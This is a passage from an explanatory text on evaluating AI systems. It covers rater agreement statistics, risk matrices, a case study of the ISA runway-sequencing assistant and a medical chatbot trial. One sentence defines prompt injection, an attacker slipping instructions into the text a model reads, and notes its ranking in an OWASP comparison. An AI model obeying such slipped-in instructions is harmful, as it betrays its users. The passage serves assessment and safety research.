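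The team has to fix the gates, like the other acceptance criteria, before it sees the answers. In the HAIQU review of the runway assistant ISA, some requirements were unmet. Stroeve and colleagues explain that these were not seen as essential because controllers constantly supervise the tool, and they want the "no" answers reviewed again at a later stage. Their explanation may be correct, but such a judgement is most convincing when a team has named the essential requirements in advance.

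The best rule for combining answers depends on how the things they describe work together. If a system needs every part to work, such as a warning, an operator who reads it and a valve that closes, the lowest score should determine the result. If either of two arrangements is enough, the higher score should count. Stelling and colleagues do this for some criteria, so a company can get full credit for thorough evaluations by outsiders even if its own are weak. An average suits qualities that can compensate for each other, such as how fast a display is and how easy it is to learn.

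### Agreement between assessors

Scores also depend on who gives them. Suppose two assessors separately answer the same 40 yes-or-no questions, with these results:

| | B answers "yes" | B answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers "yes" | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| A answers "no" | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

They agree on 32 questions, or 80%. But each of them answers "yes" 85% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random at that rate. Both would say "yes" to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the questions and "no" to 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, which makes a chance agreement of 74.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the assessors got from chance agreement towards complete agreement:

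kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

If the assessors had both answered "yes" to 16 questions and "no" to 16, and disagreed on the other eight with each saying "yes" to four, they would still have agreed on 80%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.60. When nearly all answers are "yes", chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can bring actual agreement close to it or even below it. For example, two assessors who both say "yes" to 38 of 40 questions and disagree on the other two, with each saying "no" to one, agree 95% of the time but have a kappa slightly below zero. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this a paradox because people expect kappa to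 rise with agreement.

Critics say that kappa uses an unrealistic model of chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that two experts may both answer "yes" to most questions because "yes" is correct, and kappa does not account for this knowledge. Some researchers prefer AC1, a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet that estimates chance agreement differently. For the 40 questions above, AC1 is 0.73 and kappa is 0.22, so a supplier could truthfully report the higher figure while a critic reports the lower one.

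Assessors should therefore publish the whole table, along with the agreement on "yes" and "no" answers separately. Of the 68 "yes" answers that the two assessors gave between them, 60 matched, or 88%. Of the 12 "no" answers, only 4 matched, or 33%. When one assessor found a failure, the other usually did not. This is the most important result in the table for a safety assessment, so the low kappa is a useful warning, even if it exaggerates the overall disagreement.

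The coefficient also needs an interval. With only 40 questions, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.22 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports a similar result from real data. It compared experts' ranking of security risks in language model applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, was first in the experts' ranking but twelfth in the incident data.

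On a scale with more than two steps, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this is wrong for safety ratings, where the size of the disagreement matters. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, but the result depends on how quickly the penalty grows. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one step on 97%. Weighted kappa was 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the distance.

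Some of these disagreements had a specific cause. The documents described certain security checks, but it was unclear whether the software enforced them.

### How differently evaluators judge the same design

Usability researchers have studied disagreement between evaluators for decades. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. They found 93 problems in total, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by just one.

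Researchers often measure such overlap by dividing the number of problems that both evaluators found by the number that at least one of them found. If one finds ten problems, the other finds eight and six are the same, the agreement is 6 / 12 = 50%. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of 11 studies, found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators also differed, as did judgements of severe problems. The review attributes this to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* suggests expecting about 17% agreement when evaluators have little in common, for example when they use different methods, tasks or test users.

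The review of the startle assistant FOCUS raised 27 issues, but a second group of reviewers might have produced a rather different list. *The evaluator effect* recommends using several evaluators, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

A fixed grid removes one source of variation by asking everyone the same questions, but their answers can still differ widely. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. They gave the same overall verdict on only 37% of the skills, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most. They had no worked examples to align their standards beforehand. *MedSkillAudit* treats the experts' disagreement as a realistic benchmark for an automated rater. This is a weak standard because a rater that differs from the experts as much as they differ from each other could still be wrong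 about many skills.

Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated 25 threats after practising on two examples, and pairs of raters arrived at the same severity band 92% of the time. The practice may have helped. The method may have helped too, because people rated individual factors and a formula calculated the band, so two people could disagree about several factors and still get the same band.

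Assessors can disagree by more than the difference they are trying to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without add-on skills. Experts rated the agents with skills 0.39 points higher on average, but two experts rating the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. The researchers therefore treat their findings as exploratory. A hospital comparing two suppliers should have several people rate both before it relies on a small difference.

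Some assessors are stricter than others. In *ROBoto2* (2025), two reviewers used an established question grid to judge possible bias in 20 clinical trials. One tended to see "some concerns" or "high risk" where the other saw "low risk". They reached full agreement after they met and went back to the official guidance. The original answers are still worth keeping after such a meeting, because the next pair of reviewers will probably start with similar differences.

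A meeting may not help if the experts have different values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using a shared scoring guide. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. This measure is near 1 when raters agree closely and near 0 when their ratings hardly distinguish one response from another. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

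Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would produce a compromise that may match nobody's clinical judgement. With so few raters, the study can't show how common each view is. But it shows that a low coefficient doesn't always mean somebody made a mistake, so assessors should ask the raters for their reasons before rewriting the question or replacing a rater.

Language models can score answers cheaply, but they need the same checks. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a model gave documents an average of 15.6 points, while trained people gave them 10.7. A model that scores higher than people do can still be useful for ranking if it puts the documents in the right order. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proves that a model can rank every pair of answers to a task correctly while its average score for that task is wrong by any amount. A team that wants to use a model with a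 pass mark therefore has to compare the model's pass and fail decisions with people's.

### Keeping disagreement and ignorance visible

The median usually summarizes ordinal answers better than the mean because it depends only on their order. In the earlier handover example, the three nurses' estimates were 4, 5 and 5, and the other three people's were 9, 8 and 9. The mean is 6.7 and the median is 6.5, but nobody expected 6 or 7. The report should therefore also give the range, from 4 to 9, and each group's median, 5 for the nurses and 9 for the others.

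A minority answer can also be correct. Nine nurses may say that warnings always name the right patient, while the tenth describes a night when a warning named the patient in the next bed. If the log confirms this, the tenth nurse is right, and the other nine haven't yet seen the fault. The grid should record the minority's answer and the reason for it, and the assessor should explain any decision to set it aside.

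The choice of weights can also hide disagreement, so recalculating the score with other reasonable weights is useful. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Anthropic comes first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. The published order of these two companies therefore depends on weights that reasonable people could dispute, but Cohere, with 8%, would be far behind them under any weights.

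Stroeve and colleagues rate each performance area as acceptable (green), tolerable (orange) or unacceptable (red), where "tolerable" means a medium result that strengths in other areas may justify. If the evidence can't separate two levels, they show the uncertainty by giving the area both colours. Several areas got all three in the first assessment of ISA. An area that nobody has assessed gets no colour.

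The rule would change the earlier "partly met" verdict on whether nurses can name the reading that set off a warning. The test had only 20 nurses, of whom 13 succeeded, so the true share could be below 50%. That would be "not met", so the row should be both orange and red. If 130 of 200 nurses had succeeded, the plausible range would be about 58% to 71%, and the row should be orange alone.

Assigning several colours is more honest than assigning one, but it can also be used to postpone a decision. Each extra colour should come with a test that could remove it, a person responsible and a date. The sensible rule for a gate is that the system can't pass while red remains possible. Stroeve and colleagues also say that a design fails if too many areas are merely tolerable without enough strengths to offset them, but they give no number, so the people who set the acceptance criteria have to choose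 one in advance.

### The faults of risk matrices

A risk matrix combines two ordinal scales, likelihood and severity, so it has the problems of both. It can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a hospital calls a fault frequent if it happens at least ten times a year, and severe if it adds at least ten days to a patient's stay. One fault happens nine times a year and adds nine days each time, or 81 days in total. The matrix rates it green, for low risk, because it is neither frequent nor severe. Another fault happens once a year and adds 11 days. The matrix rates it orange, for higher risk, because it is severe, although it adds less than a seventh as many days in total.

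*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives further examples of such reversals, including one based on a US military standard. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as is normal where people already work hard to prevent the worst accidents.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this criticism on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. They calculated each risk by multiplying frequency by severity and placed it in a matrix. The risks in the green category differed by a factor of 1,000. That figure depends partly on the severity values, from 10 to 100,000, which the researchers chose by judgement. The real infections produced no reversals between colours, but reversals appeared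 when the researchers added invented risks that followed the pattern in the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions without determining them.

People also interpret the labels differently. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, cites a 2009 study in which people took "very likely" to mean a probability of anywhere from 43% to 99%. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cites research in which ratings in risk matrices varied enormously from person to person. The paper recommends defining each level of the result clearly, preferably with numbers.

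*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines each likelihood level by a range of odds and adds familiar examples. This is a good idea, but the examples need checking. Its table gives seven heads in a row as an example of odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, although the probability is 1 in 128.

Adding levels helps only if the data can support them. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* explains that too few categories lump different risks together, while too many can reduce confidence in the result when data are scarce. A single severity scale may also fit some harms better than others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its experts may have found the severity thresholds easier to picture for security attacks than for gradual social and economic change, which could have affected their ratings.

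Finally, a matrix gives no way to add risks. Ten green faults on one ward may do more harm than a single orange one, and a team can turn an orange fault into several green ones by splitting it into smaller parts. A matrix is still useful for sorting a long list quickly and starting a discussion. When the team has frequencies and a common measure of harm, such as extra days in hospital, it should multiply them and compare the results.

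### When a single score is useful

*CORTEX* (2025) argues that AI governance needs a composite risk score because assessments without numbers are hard to use in audits and other formal reviews. It also criticises the EU's AI Act for using broad categories that don't allow finer distinctions. But an audit mainly needs a clear rule that others can check, such as "no gate failed, and no area is red", which doesn't require a score.

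A better reason to combine scores is that it allows comparison. Stelling and colleagues used their scores to calculate what a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median of 18%, which suggests that companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. This would not have been visible in a list of 780 separate judgements. The gap is so large that small errors in the scores would not change the conclusion.

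Two companies with close scores on one index can rank in the opposite order on another. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but on another index, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scores 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they count only written commitments in the companies' safety frameworks, whereas other assessments also include safety research and published test results. Both indexes could be accurate, but a reader who sees only the totals might think they conflict on which company is safer.

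Scores can also show whether a system is improving, as long as the questions, weights and assessors stay the same. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed for this purpose. However, their organisation's first assessment, in 2024, covered all public documents, while the new one covers only the frameworks. A company's score could therefore fall from the first to the second even if its practices had not changed. Whenever a team changes its grid, it should score at least one old version of the system with the new questions to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the grid.

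A single score is hardest to justify when someone has to approve a system that could seriously hurt people. Good answers can offset a dangerous failure in the average, and the assessors disagree too much to justify two decimal places. If the waterworks improved its manuals and displays, its score could rise from 0.85 to 0.90 while operators still failed to notice wrong doses. The manager can use the score to track smaller improvements, but approval should depend on the gates.

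## A full assessment worked through: an AI assistant for runway sequencing

Stroeve and colleagues applied these steps to ISA, a prototype runway assistant for the control tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. Controllers have used ISA in a simulator but not with real traffic. Stroeve and colleagues chose it from the six systems in the HAIKU project because it was fairly mature, it shared real decisions with its users, and its managers were willing to take part.

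### How ISA works

ISA first predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, based on the aircraft's characteristics, position and speed. The developers trained two models, one for each direction of runway use. The training data came from about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. The models use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, although *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes ISA as a neural network.

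A conventional optimisation program then works out the order in which aircraft should use the runway. It takes into account predicted landing times, the departing aircraft's gates, taxi times and take-off slots, and the turbulence each type of aircraft leaves behind. Another module writes a short explanation of any change, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast".

On the controller's screen, each aircraft has an electronic strip with a number showing its place in the sequence. When ISA moves a fast British Airways arrival ahead of a KLM departure, for example, the numbers blink and a magenta box marks the change.

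There is no button for accepting or rejecting the proposal. A controller who agrees follows the new order and clears the British Airways flight to land. To keep the old order, the controller selects the KLM flight on the screen and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA then restores that order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. No aircraft moves, because the crews still wait for the controller's spoken clearance. But a controller who looks at the screen after the blinking has stopped may not realise that the order has changed.

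### The scope and the two critical scenarios

The assessment covered seven of the ten performance areas: safety, resilience, human factors, efficiency, accountability, responsibility and liability. It left out security and both kinds of sustainability. Security is the most serious omission, because an attacker who could alter the position data could also alter the sequence.

Stroeve and colleagues assessed two stages of the design. The first prototype had early versions of the sequencing program, the display and the explanations. The developers compared its sequences with those that controllers produced in exercises. The final prototype worked in real time and had a better display.

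The list of varying conditions included shift handovers, blocked radio channels, a sudden breakdown of ISA, and winds or military aircraft that were missing from the training data. Stroeve and colleagues used the list to build two critical scenarios, each with one version in which ISA's prediction is right and one in which it is wrong.

In the first scenario, an arriving aircraft is first in the sequence and a departing one is waiting beside the runway. ISA calculates that the departure has time to go first and swaps them. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the blinking. After a moment of confusion, the controller follows the order on the screen and clears the departure for take-off. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its crew has to break off the landing (a go-around). This can happen even if ISA's prediction was right, because the controller's delay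 may use up the gap.

Some controllers had already overlooked the arrows that marked a new sequence in the first simulator trial, according to *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024). Yet in a design review in the same paper, the answer to whether ISA's alerts attract attention is yes, because "the alert is pretty clear".

In the second scenario, the departure is first until ISA moves the arrival ahead of it because it calculates that the gap has become too short. The controller disagrees and clears the departure anyway. The table shows how the outcome depends on ISA's prediction and includes a third kind of response for comparison.

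| What the controller does | ISA's prediction is right | ISA's prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the change, then follows the screen | The delay uses up the gap, and the arrival has to go around | The gap was too short from the start, and the arrival has to go around |
| Notices the change and rejects it | The arrival may have to go around | The departure leaves on time |
| Notices the change and accepts it | Normal use | Not in either scenario |

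Stroeve and colleagues present their two scenarios only as illustrations, but they leave out an important case, in which an attentive controller accepts wrong advice. The whole design relies on the controller as its safeguard. Here that safeguard has failed, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake.

### The methods and their findings

Stroeve and colleagues report the following effort for each method.

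| Method | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups and early designs | 10 | 5 days |
| Task analysis | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety Scanning | 2 | Under 2 hours, plus 1 hour of analysis |
| Hazard study (HAZOP) | 6 or 7 | 1 day |
| HAIQU | 6 | 1 day |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | 8 | 90 days, including preparation and analysis |
| Interview about accountability and responsibility | 2 | Half a day |

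The number of participants in the hazard study is uncertain because Stroeve and colleagues list six by role in one place and give a total of seven in another.

In the **focus groups**, designers, tower controllers and supervisors decided who should do what. They agreed, for example, that ISA should suggest no more than the next three aircraft and that controllers should handle emergencies. The **task analysis** then described each moment of a resequencing: what the aircraft were doing, what the controller believed, and what ISA had calculated. It gave the hazard study a list of steps to examine but produced no recommendations itself.

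For **Safety Scanning**, one expert answered the tool's 108 questions with a moderator's help. This took less than two hours, or about a minute per question. Even so, the expert found several gaps. The designers had not yet considered fuel emergencies, hijackings or military activity. They also needed to find out how ISA can fail and whether controllers would notice, since people may stop checking advice that is usually right. The expert thought training should show controllers examples of ISA's errors.

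Stroeve and colleagues call the scan "very effective" and recommend it for early designs. But the expert mentioned that two simulations had already shown a workload benefit, so this design was well advanced when the scan took place. Some of the gaps would have been easier to fix if someone had asked the same questions earlier.

The hazard study took place in Madrid between the two main simulator trials. Besides a chair and a secretary, the listed participants were ISA's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor, and three controllers who had used ISA in the first trial. The organisers promised not to attribute any comments. No data scientists took part, so the group could examine what ISA displays and how controllers react, but not how faults arise in the data or calculations.

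The group applied guidewords to normal use, a shift handover and a go-around. For the guideword "not done", it considered what would happen if ISA failed to notice that an arriving aircraft was too fast. The group expected controllers to reorder the aircraft themselves, perhaps a little late if they had come to rely on ISA. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the group did not see this as a safety problem, although its table lists an unsafe landing sequence as a possible consequence.

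With "other than", ISA raises a false alarm and changes the order for no good reason. The group considered this more serious because it could damage trust and create a dangerous sequence. It suggested a short delay before a new sequence takes effect, a function to accept or reject it, and training on false alarms. It also recommended simulator scenarios in which ISA is wrong, to see whether controllers notice. The controllers proposed using ISA only some of the time to keep their skills.

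By the end of the day, the controllers and the product owner were confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures. The simulator scenarios they had just recommended would have tested this prediction.

Kirwan and colleagues found further problems using a different hazard analysis. If the connection between ISA and the screen fails, the controller keeps seeing an old sequence, so the display has to show whether the connection is working. Unannounced flights from a flying school appear on the radar without an electronic strip, and the controller has to create one and fit it into the sequence by hand.

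After the first simulator trial, the design team spent a day with human factors specialists going through the 95 **HAIQU** requirements that applied at this stage. These covered every area except training and organisational readiness. The table summarises three of the published rows.

| Question | Design team's answer | Met? | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users ask how uncertain the advice is? | "No uncertainty estimates at the moment" | No | Add estimates to the more detailed explanations |
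| Can users see which data the AI used and which it ignored? | The team had not developed the deepest levels of explanation, which would show this | No | Show unusual data at a less detailed level |
| Can the AI tell users that they have misunderstood it? | It blinks and shows an exclamation mark next to the strip | Yes | None |

The weakness in the first row is real. A prediction for ordinary traffic looks the same on the screen as one for a wind missing from the training data, so controllers cannot tell when to be more careful. The third answer is too favorable, because a signal that controllers don't understand can hardly correct their misunderstandings. In the later simulator trial, controllers asked the designers to clarify what the blinking and the exclamation mark meant.

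Eight controllers took part in the simulation in spring 2025, each in a separate session. They were 23 to 48 years old and had 3 to 17 years of experience. After training on ISA, they worked through a long scenario in a full simulator of the Alicante tower, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They could choose whether to use ISA. An interviewer then asked them about its usefulness, accuracy and performance.

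All eight agreed that ISA adapted to their decisions. Controllers also liked the explanations and found ISA useful as an additional safety net. They asked for more visible sequence changes, sounds for critical warnings, faster updates, and shorter explanations in heavy traffic. Some wanted more time to react. Controllers also found ISA rather conservative and sometimes inefficient, partly because they differ in how much spacing they prefer. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that ISA currently makes no difference to efficiency, although its main purpose is to make better use of the runway.

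These findings are mostly opinions. The acceptance criteria were relative to current operations, but Stroeve and colleagues report no sessions without ISA for comparison. They also don't report how many go-arounds occurred, how many aircraft used the runway per hour, or how often controllers followed ISA's advice. The controllers' positive impressions are encouraging, but they can't show that the tower performed better or more safely with ISA.

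For the **interview**, a human factors and safety expert put 40 questions to a director of the air traffic company helping to develop ISA. They discussed an imagined near-collision on the runway that happened some time after ISA's introduction and was reported on local and national social media. The director said that the safety director would take charge, the controller would be relieved of duty, and the company would switch ISA off while checking it. The director found the exercise useful and, when asked which research was most urgent, chose ways to prevent controllers from losing their skills.

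Many of the answers were promises. When asked whether the company monitors the AI's errors, the director replied "100%!" and then described what the company would do in the future, since it had no AI in operation yet. Stroeve and colleagues still included in their list of ISA's weaknesses that nobody had yet defined how to monitor risks and learn from experience with it. They describe the interview as experimental, and in a real assessment they would ask for documents to support the answers.

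### How the ratings changed

Stroeve and colleagues combined the findings into ratings for both design stages. They entered more than one level in a cell when they could not decide between them.

| Performance area | First prototype | Final prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable | Acceptable or tolerable |
| Resilience | Acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable | Acceptable or tolerable |
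| Human factors | Acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable | Acceptable or tolerable |
| Accountability | Acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable | Acceptable or tolerable |
| Responsibility | Acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable | Acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable |
| Liability | Not assessed | Tolerable or unacceptable |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Tolerable |

Responsibility did not improve, even though the director's answers were positive. Nobody had defined what ISA's developers would be responsible for. Controllers would remain responsible for every decision, even if they came to rely on ISA too much.

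Liability raises a similar problem. Because ISA only advises, a controller may be legally liable for the result of accepting a wrong proposal or rejecting a correct one. Stroeve and colleagues argue that blaming the controller could be unfair. If ISA is nearly always right and the airport schedules more traffic because of it, controllers will naturally rely on it. New controllers may never gain enough experience without ISA to know when to overrule it.

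Aviation has a principle called *just culture*, which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes that a colleague would probably have made too. Nobody knows how courts would apply it to AI advice. Stroeve and colleagues therefore suggest arguing invented cases in a "legal sandbox" before a real accident happens. They acknowledge that their analysis of liability is speculative.

The improved safety rating is hard to justify. The main evidence for it is that controllers considered ISA a useful safety net. But Stroeve and colleagues also note that controllers might miss a sequencing error, which could contribute to a runway incursion (an aircraft being on the runway when it should not be). They mark the effect of this as uncertain. Without evidence of how often controllers would miss such an error, "unacceptable" should have remained a possible rating for safety.

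The rating for resilience has the same weakness. The developers trained ISA's landing predictions on simulated traffic and tested the system in a simulator, so the trial could not show how well the predictions work in real conditions. Stroeve and colleagues raise this concern, yet they now rule out an unacceptable result.

Their overall decision was more cautious than these ratings. They concluded that ISA needed improvement at its current readiness level and could not advance to level 7, which would have meant testing it in a working tower. The final prototype had completed level 5. The simulation could have brought it to level 6, but controllers found problems that prevented this. Elsewhere, Stroeve and colleagues call ISA a level 6 system, which slightly overstates the maturity their own assessment found.

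### What the assessment achieved

ISA's designers and managers accepted all the published examples of advice. Most of these can be traced to particular methods:

- Make sequence changes more visible, add optional sounds and give explanations earlier (simulation).
- Show how certain ISA is about its advice (HAIQU).
- Train controllers to recognise conditions in which ISA is less reliable (Safety Scanning and the hazard study).
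- Have controllers work without ISA from time to time (the hazard study, with support from the director's concern about skills).
- Define the responsibilities of developers, maintenance engineers, controllers and managers (the interview and the analysis of liability).

This is a good result for a prototype. An ordinary simulator trial would probably have produced the first group of changes but might well have missed the last. The assessment also alerted the managers to unclear responsibilities before anyone had used ISA with real aircraft. However, Stroeve and colleagues do not report a later version of ISA with these changes, so the accepted advice may not have been carried out.

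Some of the advice also conflicts. Making ISA less conservative could increase traffic but reduce safety margins. Tailoring it to each controller's style could make it more efficient, but Stroeve and colleagues warn that this could reduce its value for safety and complicate teamwork. Tailoring could also increase the liability of a controller who had chosen smaller margins before an accident. If ISA learned these preferences while in use, it would become an adaptive system, which their framework does not cover.

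### What it left open

The main gap is that nobody tested whether controllers notice wrong advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* records an earlier "yes" to this question, but the justification mentions only pilots. Safety Scanning raised the question again, and the hazard study recommended a test while a second simulator trial was still to come, but that trial didn't include one. Stroeve and colleagues don't explain why, but they now recommend inserting errors into future simulations.

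The extra effort is unlikely to be a good reason for leaving wrong proposals out of the simulation. If everyone listed in the effort summary worked full-time for the stated number of days, the simulation took 720 of 795 person-days, or about 91%. Adding a few wrong proposals to sessions already planned would have required some preparation, but far less than a new trial, and would have provided evidence on the question that mattered most for the safety rating.

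The assessment was not very independent either. ISA's design team answered the HAIQU questions, and its product owner took part in the hazard study. Barry Kirwan, one of the three assessors, had developed the question set behind HAIQU and had already published work on ISA with people involved in its development. Another assessor, Mariken Everdij, had helped write the questions for Safety Scanning. Their knowledge was valuable, and the critical findings show that they did not simply approve the design. But they were partly judging methods they had helped create, so an outsider should at least have checked the verdicts.

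Stroeve and colleagues conclude that the methods appeared suitable and used resources efficiently. They acknowledge that they did not compare their framework with any other approach or study how its methods relate to each other. It is therefore unclear whether fewer methods, such as the simulation and the interview alone, would have led to the same changes. Their other stated limits are the small number of methods for security and liability, the focus on aviation, and the exclusion of adaptive and generative AI. They describe any evaluation of the framework at this stage as "partial or provisional".

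Finally, the assessment doesn't estimate the probability of a runway incursion with or without ISA, so it doesn't show whether ISA would make the airport safer. Stroeve and colleagues propose a computer model of the aircraft, pilots, controllers and ISA. Running it many times with different reaction times and traffic levels would show how often incursions occur in the model. But the result would depend heavily on how often controllers notice ISA's errors, and the modellers would have to guess this rate until someone measures it.

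## Testing the answers against how people use the system

To find out how often people notice an AI's errors, evaluators have to show them errors and watch what they do. Many other answers in a grid need a similar test, because people can feel confident and satisfied, and trust the system, even when the results are poor.

People often stay confident because they never learn about their mistakes. A nurse may remember the patients the hospital alert caught and never hear about those it missed. Satisfaction depends on things users can judge, such as speed and clear wording, but they may be unable to tell whether the advice was correct. Trust is an attitude, and a nurse who says she distrusts the system may still accept its advice when six warnings appear at once. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), researchers keep producing new trust scales but still need to establish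 how reliable and valid they are.

An assessor can test an answer by turning it into a prediction about behaviour, as in these examples for the hospital alert.

| Answer in the grid | What to observe |
|---|---|
| "Nurses read the explanations" | How often they open one before acting, according to the system's log |
| "Staff trust the system the right amount" | How often they follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong |
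| "The training is good enough" | How many wrong warnings newly trained nurses catch |

The assessor should choose situations in which the answer could turn out to be false.

### A trial of medical chatbots

A large randomised trial shows how much a capable AI's performance can fall when people use it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

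The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and used a language model to simulate the patient in further conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
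|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| A model playing the patient and using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People given a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

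The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly told the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

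Users lost more information between the conversation and their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions. The two groups were judging from different experience, because only the GPT-4o group had just used a chatbot. Still, a grid that recorded only willingness to recommend would have counted GPT-4o as a success. Stated confidence was more informative, since people tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right level of care.

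The gap between models and users is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The models working alone also received a complete, well-written description that no real patient would type. The participants were not ill, and may have made less effort than someone in pain would. The models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. A newer chatbot might ask better questions, but a higher medical exam score would not show that it does, because Bean and colleagues found that scores on relevant exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model.

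The simulated patients were no substitute for people either. They did better on average than the human participants, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the participants' success. Their results also varied too little. For the level of care, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario produced either ten correct answers out of ten or none. A better model might imitate patients more closely, but an assessor would need results from real people to check this.

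### Turning one answer into a trial

The waterworks described earlier failed the gate question on whether operators notice wrong advice. If it redesigns the display and changes its answer to "yes", the assessors can test the new answer with *seeded errors*, which are wrong AI outputs they insert to see whether people notice and correct them.

In this invented trial, 40 operators each work two half-day shifts in a simulator. In one shift, the AI proposes 40 chlorine doses, four of them unsafe, and applies each dose unless the operator steps in. In the other, the operator sets 40 doses without AI. The shifts use two equally difficult sets of situations. Half the operators have AI for one set and half for the other, so every situation occurs both with and without it. Half the operators work the AI shift first, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The acceptance criterion is that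 operators correct at least 90% of the unsafe proposals before the water leaves the plant.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Unsafe proposals that operators changed or stopped | 132 of 160 (83%) |
| Delay | Unsafe proposals that they corrected before the water left the plant | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Over-reliance | Unsafe doses after wrong advice, minus unsafe doses in the same situations without AI | 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points |
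| Wrongful rejection | Safe proposals that operators overrode | 72 of 1,440 (5%) |

The system fails, and the answer in the grid should go back to "no". The separate measures help explain why. Operators noticed 12 unsafe doses too late, so an earlier or louder signal might help there. The comparison without AI shows that operators would have got 10% of these situations wrong anyway, so it would be unfair to blame the AI for all 40 unsafe doses. Wrongful rejection matters because operators who override everything would score perfectly on detection.

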